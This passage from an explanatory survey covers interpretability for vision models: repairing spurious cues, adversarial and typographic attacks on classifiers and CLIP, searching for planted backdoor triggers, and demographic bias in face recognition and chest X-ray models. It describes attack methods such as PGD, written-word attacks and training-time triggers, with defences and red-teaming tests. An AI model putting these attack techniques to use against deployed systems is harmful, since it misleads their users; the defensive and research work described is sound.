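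This approach suits cues like blur, which heat maps show poorly. But each detector covers a property that someone thought of in advance, so a clean result rules out only that property. The detectors also don't show whether a particular model uses a shortcut in the data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* introduced a broader tool, AutoQC, in 2025. It produces statistics on large collections of chest X-rays and suggests a subset for people to check before anyone trains a model.

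### Retraining the last layer

Once researchers know the cue, they can try to repair the model without training it from scratch. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images in which every group is equally common. The idea is that the network has already learned what birds look like but gives the background too much weight.

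Let $u$ be 1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and let $v$ be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. Suppose the last layer computes the "water bird" score as

$$z = u + 2v$$

and answers "water bird" when the score is positive. A water bird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. In a balanced set, the background does not help to predict the bird, so retraining moves its weight towards zero. With $z = u$, the same photograph gets a score of 1.

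This repair fails if the last layer cannot separate the bird from the background. If its only input is a neuron that outputs $u + 2v$, water birds produce 3 or −1 and land birds produce −3 or 1. No weight and threshold can separate the water-bird values from the land-bird values. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious cues.

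Last-layer retraining requires knowing which group each image in the balanced set belongs to, but not understanding the network. In the example at the start of this section, the 50 mismatched birds would allow a balanced set of just 100 photographs. Interpretability can help by identifying the cue, so that someone can then label the groups by looking at the photographs.

Some methods also avoid most of the labelling. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) is part of a line of research on training without group labels. An earlier method, Just Train Twice, trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the training images the first got wrong. If the first model recognises only backgrounds, its errors are exactly the birds on mismatched backgrounds, so the method can find them even if nobody has noticed the cue. It works less well if the first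 model has memorised the unusual images, or if many of its apparent errors are due to mislabelled images.

### Removing features and editing circuits

Another kind of repair changes the network's computation directly. Neuhaus and colleagues used their decomposition of the logit for this. Their method, SpuFix, removes the positive contributions of all the components $S_k$ that people had marked as spurious for class $k$:

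$$f_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a bee on a feeder a "hummingbird" logit of 9 and a "bee" logit of 7, and the feeder contributes 4 to the "hummingbird" logit. Removing this contribution lowers that logit to 5, so the network answers "bee". To repair a different network, the method finds the direction in that network's last layer that varies most closely with the original component across the training photographs of the class. It requires no retraining or new labels.

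On the ResNet-50 used for the search, SpuFix lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that several of the new errors are not a real loss, because in classes such as "puck" the object is often outside the cropped test photograph, so the network could only have been right by using a spurious cue.

They measured the benefit with an AUC, which here is the probability that a real photograph of a class gets a higher score than one that shows only the cue. It rose from 0.630 to 0.763 for that ResNet-50. The comparison favours SpuFix somewhat, because the researchers had used the same components to find the test photographs. The gains were much smaller for stronger networks, and training on more data helped those far more. The table compares SpuFix with pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes:

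| Network | ImageNet only | With SpuFix | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained, with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.917 | 0.925 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the score of ConvNeXt-L by 0.107 and SpuFix raised it by 0.016, but neither eliminated the reliance on spurious cues. Pretraining may have helped more partly because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network has to learn to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. However, pretraining requires millions of additional labelled photographs, whereas SpuFix can be applied to a network that has already been trained.

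However, adding data can introduce new shortcuts. When Zech and colleagues combined X-rays from two hospitals, their network could use the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia, because pneumonia was more common at one than the other.

Researchers can also remove a cue by changing the components that carry it. When Gandelsman and colleagues ablated CLIP's location heads, ViT-L's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 25 points. Ablating random heads, a baseline that uses no interpretability, raised it by 10. Editing a circuit is more precise, but Żukowska and colleagues, who used it to defend against attacks that write text on images, measured how often the attacks succeeded, not worst-group accuracy.

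The gain from ablating heads is not directly comparable with those from last-layer retraining or Just Train Twice. The heads were ablated in CLIP, which had not been trained on the Waterbirds labels, whereas the other two methods learn from labelled examples of the task. A fair comparison would start from the same network and give each method the same labelled images and the same knowledge of the cue. It would also test a second, undisclosed cue, since a repair aimed at backgrounds may not stop the network from relying on a source tag in the corner of the image.

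## Adversarial attacks and the features they act on

A source tag in the corner of a photograph misleads a network by accident. An attacker can instead search for the change to an image that misleads the network most, and people often can't see that change.

### How small changes add up

Let $x$ be an image with the correct label $y$, and let $L$ be the network's loss. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than a bound $\varepsilon$:

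$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common bound on the change to each pixel is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any pixel that has moved past the bound.

A linear model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose its score is $w \cdot x$, where $x$ holds the 150,528 numbers of the cow photograph and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001. The best attack adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. This moves the score by

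$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 4.7$$

Each pixel value contributes, on average, only 0.00003 to the 4.7 shift in the score. But if the score is the difference between the "ox" and "horse" logits, that shift is enough to reduce the probability of "ox" from 99% to 47%.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because most of its contributions cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute value, adding or subtracting $\varepsilon$ at random typically changes the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than the attack. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of noise and still be easy to attack.

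Many deep networks behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly, so the same sum applies approximately. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2014. It accounts for how far a score can move, but not for why networks learn to be sensitive in the directions attackers use.

### Training on attacked images

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer attacks the current network and then updates its weights $\theta$ on the attacked images with their correct labels:

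$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

This is expensive. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training needs about eleven times as many passes through the network.

Many other defences seemed to work only because researchers had tested them with weak attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the model's gradients and others only its outputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

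*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, classified 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.3% with one, at a bound of 8/255. So an attacker could turn a correct answer into a wrong one for about 18% of all images. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so later ones may do better.

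The table shows averages for the three tests that limit the change to each pixel value. The last column compares each model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture:

| Test | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, bound 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, bound 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
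| ImageNet, bound 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

How much accuracy robust models lose depends on which ordinary models they are compared with. For about half of the models, Bunzel had no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a similar one instead. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. The ten most robust ImageNet models were 4.6 points less accurate than the median ordinary model trained without extra data, but 13.1 points less accurate than the best one. On CIFAR-10, *MixedNUTS*, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came closest to the best ordinary model, at 4.3 points below it.

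These figures also cover only attacks within the bound. A sticker or a written word changes a few pixels by much more than 8/255, so high robust accuracy on these tests doesn't show that a model would resist such an attack.

### Predictive patterns that people don't see

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that attacks work because networks use real but fragile patterns in the data. Consider a task with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f(x)$ that averages zero over the dataset. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the worst small perturbation:

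$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} y f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a network classify images, but small changes to the input can make it misleading. For telling cats from dogs, the shape of an ear might be a robust feature and a faint, fine-grained pattern in the fur a non-robust one. Ordinary training rewards both because both reduce the loss, but an attacker can reverse the fur pattern without visibly changing the photograph.

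To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in a training set so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, almost every label in the new set was wrong. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, it classified about 63% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

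In a stricter version, all images of a given class, such as dogs, received the same wrong label. A network that learned only the visible features would therefore mislabel ordinary test images, yet the new network still got about 44% of them right. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also applies to real photographs.

The result doesn't cover all adversarial examples. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran presented attacks that fooled a network, but a new network trained on the attacked images learned almost nothing useful. So at least some attacks exploit a flaw in one network rather than a pattern in the data.

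### Features that overlap

A rival explanation starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the overlap between features may be the main cause of adversarial examples. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with every direction of length 1, a later layer that reads feature $j$ gets

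$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum, which is interference from other features, usually stays small because few features are present at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with the "cat" feature. Raising each of them by 0.2 adds 0.01 to the "cat" reading, for a total of 1.0, as much as a real cat might add. The attacker can repeat this at every layer.

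Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition is linked to adversarial vulnerability, using small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each feature is rare, so varying the rarity controls the amount of superposition. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for one dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

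Changing how rare features are also changes the data, which complicates the comparison, so Gorton and Lewis trained networks on the same data with and without adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored at a given rarity. In the networks they examined more closely, it also halved the average overlap between features.

Gorton and Lewis could run only half of this experiment on a real network, because nobody knows how to directly set the amount of superposition in one. They took versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths, and fitted sparse autoencoders to their activations. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret the smaller error as a sign of less superposition and say they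 know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network discard fine detail, so its activations might vary along fewer directions and be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap.

In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 autoencoder features on average, and an image attacked with PGD activated 351. This fits the idea that attacks activate many interfering features. But a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step activated only 128, so fooling a network may not require many extra features. Images with random noise of the same size would have been a useful control, because an autoencoder trained on clean images may activate more features for any unfamiliar input.

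### Predicting the attack from the overlap

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted what the attacks should look like. Their artificial task provides separate evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to squeeze this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $v_i$ is the direction that stores evidence for class $i$ and $w_c$ is the direction that the network uses to read class $c$, the best attack from class $s$ to class $t$ changes the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to

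$$v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

Suppose a network represents cats by the direction (1, 0), dogs by (0, 1) and trucks by (−0.6, 0.8), and scores each class by taking the dot product of the activation with that class's direction. An input with 1.0 of cat and 0.8 of dog has the activation (1, 0.8), so the network classifies it as a cat. If an attacker adds 0.2 of truck, the activation becomes (0.88, 0.96) and the network classifies the input as a dog, even though it still contains more evidence for a cat than for anything else. If trucks had a third dimension to themselves, the addition would not have changed the cat and dog scores.

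In the experiments, the perturbations that PGD found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with those the formula predicted, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct label.

The theory also suggests why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When all the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

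They then tested vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, with an extra narrow layer before the final classification. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Across many attacks, the correlation between these side effects and those predicted from the overlaps was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

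Some of the correlation at two dimensions is unavoidable. The class scores are dot products with ten vectors in a plane, so a move from "truck" towards "car" has to change most of the other scores too. The two-dimensional layer also lowered the model's accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. A more realistic test increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, instead of adding a narrow layer. This reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These results show that overlap shapes an attack's side effects, but not that overlap makes the attack possible.

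### What would tell the explanations apart

Both explanations predict that attacks transfer between networks. In one case the networks learn the same fragile patterns, and in the other they arrange their features alike because they learn from similar data. To explain the relabelling experiment, Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks combine interfering pieces of useful computations and that a new network can learn from these pieces, but they did not test this.

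Simple models show that neither fragile patterns nor overlapping features are necessary for adversarial vulnerability. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, all the evidence is genuine, so there are no fragile patterns to exploit, yet compression alone makes the network vulnerable. The linear model at the start of this section has only one score and no features that could overlap, but an attacker can still move that score by 4.7. Stevinson and colleagues also conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and they see their account as complementing the others.

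How much each cause contributes in real networks is an open question. Researchers could test this by training several networks on the same photographs with different amounts of superposition. If superposition is the main cause, the networks with little of it should resist attacks even though the photographs contain the same fragile patterns. But this would require a way to control superposition in real networks, or at least a better measure of it than an autoencoder's error.

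The relabelling experiment could provide another test. If a perturbation towards "cat" consists of patterns that real cats have, any capable network should learn from it. If it consists of parts of unrelated features, like the truck evidence in the example, a network whose features overlap differently should learn little from it. A researcher could make the new network's features less similar to those of the attacked network and see whether the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs drops.

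If InceptionV1's neurons are as free of superposition as Cammarata argues, and adversarial attacks work as well on the network as on others, superposition can't be the main reason the attacks succeed.

### Whether robust networks are easier to interpret

If superposition causes both adversarial examples and neurons that respond to unrelated things, adversarial training should make networks easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis cite earlier work that found that neurons matched human concepts much more often in adversarially trained networks. Stevinson and colleagues cite several findings that these networks' pixel gradients follow directions meaningful to people. Feature visualisations of these networks are also clearer, which is why Neuhaus and colleagues searched a robust ResNet-50 for spurious cues.

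The non-robust-feature account also predicts clearer pictures after adversarial training, so they don't favour either explanation. Gradient ascent on an ordinary network can raise an activation with faint patterns that look like noise to people. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to those patterns, so gradient ascent has to use larger, more visible ones.

They also provide limited evidence that people can predict what the network will do. A direct test would give people the same prediction tasks for two networks that differ only in adversarial training. Even if people predicted the robust network more accurately, an auditor could not use it to explain an ordinary network that is already deployed, since the two may rely on different features.

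### Written words that override the object

In a typographic attack, someone puts a note with a word on it next to an object, and CLIP may name the word instead of the object. The attacker needs no gradients and does not have to hide the change. Gabriel Goh and colleagues described the problem in 2021. CLIP learned from web images whose captions often repeat the text in the picture, so recognizing that text helped it match images to captions.

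In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated where in CLIP the text in an image affects its output. They added wrong class names to photographs from ImageNet-100 and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. The object probe's accuracy rose steadily across layers, while the word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the last layer. Most of the gains in accuracy came from attention layers, whereas MLPs tended to lower it.

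They next looked for the attention heads responsible, using 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom. For each head, they measured how much of the attention that the class token gives to patches goes to the text:

$$T = \text{average over images of } \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{\text{cls},t}}{\sum_{t \in \text{patches}} A_{\text{cls},t}}$$

If a head gives 0.5 of its attention to patches, including 0.3 to patches with text, its score for that image is 0.6. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, had unusually high scores.

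Dyslexify goes through the heads from the highest score down and sets what each one adds to the class token to zero. It skips a head if removing it doesn't improve accuracy on images with added text. It stops once accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten skipped heads in a row. In ViT-B it removed only 8 of 144 heads. These are the results on ImageNet-100 for five sizes of OpenCLIP, where the last column shows the change in accuracy on a separate test of reading words:

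| Model | No text: before → after | Text added: before → after | Text added, then blurred | Word reading (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | −30.5 |
| ViT-L | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | −30.3 |
| ViT-H | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | −12.2 |
| ViT-G | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | −13.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | −20.4 |

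Accuracy on images with added text rose by 17 to 22 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. The largest loss on any ordinary dataset was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on a dataset of aircraft types. The defence also worked on photographs with real handwritten notes, with gains of 9 to 31 points across three collections. As expected, the defended models lose considerable reading ability, because the method removes the heads used to recognise text. This loss makes them unsuitable for tasks such as interpreting signs.

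In another experiment, Hufe and colleagues kept the selected heads but varied their attention to patches. The attacks' effectiveness rose and fell with that attention, which is good evidence that these heads pass information about the text to the model's answer.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no interpretability, in which they used a text detector to find the added words and blurred them before CLIP received the image. This beat Dyslexify for all five models on ImageNet-100 and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images. The comparison may favour blurring, because printed words are easy for a detector to find. Blurring also has to run on every image, while Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no computation afterwards. But someone who cares only about resisting printed text would have little reason to use interpretability.

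Text can also mislead medical models. Hufe and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding words to the images lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

Hufe and colleagues did not test their defence against attackers who know about it. They argue that such a test isn't feasible because an attacker can't compute gradients through written words. But the lack of gradients doesn't seem to rule out a test, since an attacker could still try different styles of text and keep whichever works best.

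### Finding the reading heads without labels

Dyslexify needs images with class labels to choose its heads. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a method that doesn't need class labels. They train transcoders to predict an attention layer's output from sparse features, each of which belongs to a single head.

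To find the reading heads, they collect the $N$ images that most activate a feature, encode each as a CLIP vector $e_i$, and compute the average similarity between them:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A feature for Siamese cats is active for similar pictures, so its clarity is high. A feature for text may have low clarity because it can be active for a book cover, a product label and a watermark, which otherwise have little in common. Liu and colleagues show two text features in ViT-B with clarity scores of 0.23 and 0.27, and two object features with scores of 0.70 and 0.72. They select the heads whose average clarity is unusually low for their layer. For a second score, they add a strip of text to each image and measure how much of a feature's activation depends on it.

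At test time, the selected heads can pass on information from the class token but not from patches. An adaptive version applies this restriction only when a head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text. The table gives average accuracies for five OpenCLIP models. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, trains an extra token for the text encoder. RTA-100 and Disentangling are collections of typographic attacks, and the last column uses photographs to which an image editor added text such as neon signs.

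| Defence | No attack | RTA-100 | Disentangling | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Text strip | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Clarity, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 74.8% |

The largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Disentangling, but that collection has fewer than 200 images. Liu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. Hufe and colleagues, using more data, reported better average results for Dyslexify, with 68.5% on RTA-100 and 70.7% on Disentangling.

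The averages also obscure a 3.3-point drop in the largest model's accuracy on ordinary images when heads were selected by clarity. That is more than the "up to 1%" that Liu and colleagues state in their summary. The adaptive version reduced the loss to 0.4 points, but they set its threshold by measuring accuracy on attacked images with known labels, so only the simpler clarity method works entirely without labels.

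Liu and colleagues also removed the same number of heads at random, 20 times for each model. The average effect on images with generated text ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. Selecting heads by clarity beat even the best random set for every model, though by only 0.2 points for the largest model. The choice of heads therefore matters, but a random set can sometimes work nearly as well against the attack.

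It is less clear that the sparse features are necessary. Liu and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one helped. A simple gradient measure without sparse features matched this ranking better than their text-strip score did, and came close to their clarity score on one of the two models tested. The features have a clearer advantage when no images with added text are available, because clarity needs only ordinary photographs. The photographs still have to be varied. When Liu and colleagues added words from a set of only five to all of them, the clarity ranking became much worse for ViT-B and useless for ViT-H.

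The selected heads seem to respond to how writing looks rather than what it means. In ViT-B, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words. Changing the wording is therefore unlikely to get past the defence, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that handwriting, strong distortion or low contrast might. They did not measure how much reading ability the models lose.

The defence has little effect when the image encoder feeds a language model. Liu and colleagues applied a similar procedure to the encoders of three such systems and asked the systems questions about images with misleading text. Accuracy rose slightly for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL but not for InternVL3.5. For Gemma 3, removing random heads worked about as well, except on the hardest questions. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated such a problem because many language models receive the patch tokens directly,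 which lets text reach them without passing through the class token.

### Searching for planted triggers

An attacker who can influence training can also add a trigger, such as a small picture, to some of the training images and give those images a wrong label. The trained network works normally until the trigger appears. An ordinary test set won't reveal the attack, because none of its images contain the trigger.

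Planted triggers, like planted cues, can test interpretability tools. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues built such a test by planting 12 triggers in an image classifier. The triggers were small patches, changes to the style of the whole image, and ordinary objects, such as a fork.

The first test applied 16 attribution methods to images that already contained the trigger. Even under these unusually favourable conditions, the maps often failed to highlight it. A real auditor would be worse off, because they wouldn't have the trigger and a map can only highlight something that is in the image.

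Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods that generate images from the network itself, including two new variants of their own. These methods resemble feature visualisation and can in principle produce a trigger that nobody has seen. People tried to identify the trigger from the generated images. Some methods helped, but none let them recognise the triggers reliably. A 2024 competition using the same test set a new record, but its organisers concluded that helping people find triggers reliably was still difficult.

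These tests probably make the task easier than it would be in practice. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that people could recognise and describe, and the participants knew there was something to find. A real attacker could choose a pattern with no name, and someone who saw it in a generated image might mistake it for noise.

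## Fairness across groups of people

A vision system can fail some groups of people more often than others without anyone attacking it. An auditor can check for this without looking inside the model, but needs test images, the correct answers and a record of who belongs to which group. Finding out why the error rates differ is harder, and interpretability may help with that.

### Error rates in face recognition

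In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms were also more accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

Differences in error rates between demographic groups remain large for some face recognition algorithms. NIST searches a database of faces for people who are not in it and counts how often an algorithm returns a match anyway. Each algorithm uses one similarity threshold for everyone, because a deployed system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the photo. In one example in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the rate of false matches was about 200 times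 higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. In another example, the rates were at most three times the rate for Eastern European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

The size of each group in the database affects these ratios, because a larger group creates more chances for a false match. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mostly within a group and increase in proportion to its size, correcting for group size reduces the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50.

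Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, reported how often one algorithm wrongly matched photos of two different men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, it did so in about one in 24,000 comparisons when both men were born in Poland and about one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

False matches can do serious harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026.

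Tests that don't examine a network's internals also provide some evidence about the causes of its errors. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, many failures to match two photos of the same person result from poor photography, such as under-exposure of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches between different people also occur in excellent photos, and can arise when the training data contain too few people from a group. Better lighting should therefore reduce failures to match but may do little about false matches.

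### Race in medical images

A chest X-ray can contain demographic information that people don't see. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported that networks can recognise patients' self-reported race in medical images. Judy Gichoya led the work, and a journal published the final version in 2022.

To find out where the information came from, the researchers tested whether patients' body build or diseases could explain the result, but these predicted race much less well than the images did. They also cropped the images, added noise, and filtered out either the fine detail or everything else. The networks could often still recognise race, even in some filtered images that people could hardly identify as X-rays. The information therefore seems to be spread across many regions and levels of detail, and the researchers could not isolate it.

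Differences between hospitals and their equipment might have explained some of the result, but the networks also worked on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a chest X-ray model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience. The radiologists judged sex, age and race from 480 X-rays, selected to represent each group equally. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted these attributes better than the radiologists did.

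A doctor who looks at an X-ray can't tell whether race influenced the model's diagnosis. An attribution map would help little, since it shows which regions of the image influenced the diagnosis, and the information about race doesn't seem to belong to any particular region.

### Encoding and gaps in diagnosis

If networks can recognise race, they might use it as a shortcut. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked for evidence of this in 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston. There was one network for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds.

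For each network, Yang and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could predict the attribute from the activations. They also compared how often the network missed disease in different groups. The gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 was as large as 30 percentage points for some tasks.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays with no disease, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations are consistent with networks using the attributes as shortcuts, but some training settings might increase both the encoding and the gap without one causing the other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network can encode demographic information without using it.

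Several corrections worked well on new patients from the same source. One of them, DANN, trains the network against a second network that tries to predict the patient's group from the first network's activations. In detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between age groups. DANN and another method could close this gap while keeping diagnostic performance, measured by the AUC, about the same.

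These improvements did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from other datasets and calculated the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. Five were negative, meaning that networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and three more were positive but below 0.5. Diagnostic accuracy carried over much more consistently.

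A network trained on Californian X-rays wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate in California. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about three points. Correcting the network in California could not have revealed this gap.

Measuring what a network encodes did help choose a model. Across 42 external tests, choosing networks whose activations revealed the least about a patient's group led to smaller gaps on average than choosing networks with the smallest gap in the original data. The reported p-value of about $10^{-93}$ exaggerates the certainty, because it comes from comparing 1,000 resampled averages per method rather than 42 independent tests. Still, this is a practical use of a probe, and it requires no data from the new hospital.

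### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Suppose a network represents each patient by two numbers, the first for evidence of disease and the second for sex (1 for women, 0 for men). A woman has the activation (2, 1). If the final layer has weights (1, 0), her disease score is 2, and removing the second number doesn't change it. If the weights are (1, −0.5), her score is 1.5, and every woman loses half a point because of her sex. A linear probe can predict sex equally well in both cases because the activations are identical.

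Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use separately. They took activations $X$ from six pretrained models for 230,697 X-rays and predicted them from an attribute $a$, such as sex, with a linear regression. They subtracted the predicted part $\hat{X}_a$, trained a new diagnostic classifier on what remained, and measured how much accuracy it lost:

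$$\text{dependence} = \text{AUC}(X) - \text{AUC}(X - \hat{X}_a)$$

These are average results for three of the 24 attributes, over ten findings such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart:

| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUC) | Loss in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Of the 24 attributes, sex was the easiest to read, but removing it made almost no difference. The attributes with a strong statistical link to the finding mattered most, and the strength of this link explained about half of the variation in dependence.

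However, a small loss in performance doesn't prove that a deployed classifier ignores race. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after the removal, so it could compensate with other features. Their result shows that accurate diagnosis hardly needs the linear information about race, but it doesn't show whether the original classifier used that information. The removal was also incomplete, because a small nonlinear network could still predict race from the altered activations with an AUC of 0.91.

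AUC is also a poor measure of this kind of harm, because a model can use age in a way that harms young patients without changing the AUC for that group. Suppose three ill young patients have disease scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, while three healthy ones have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.35, the model detects all three ill patients. If it subtracts 0.2 from every young patient's score, it misses one of them. The AUC among young patients is 1 in both cases, because every ill patient still scores higher than every healthy one.

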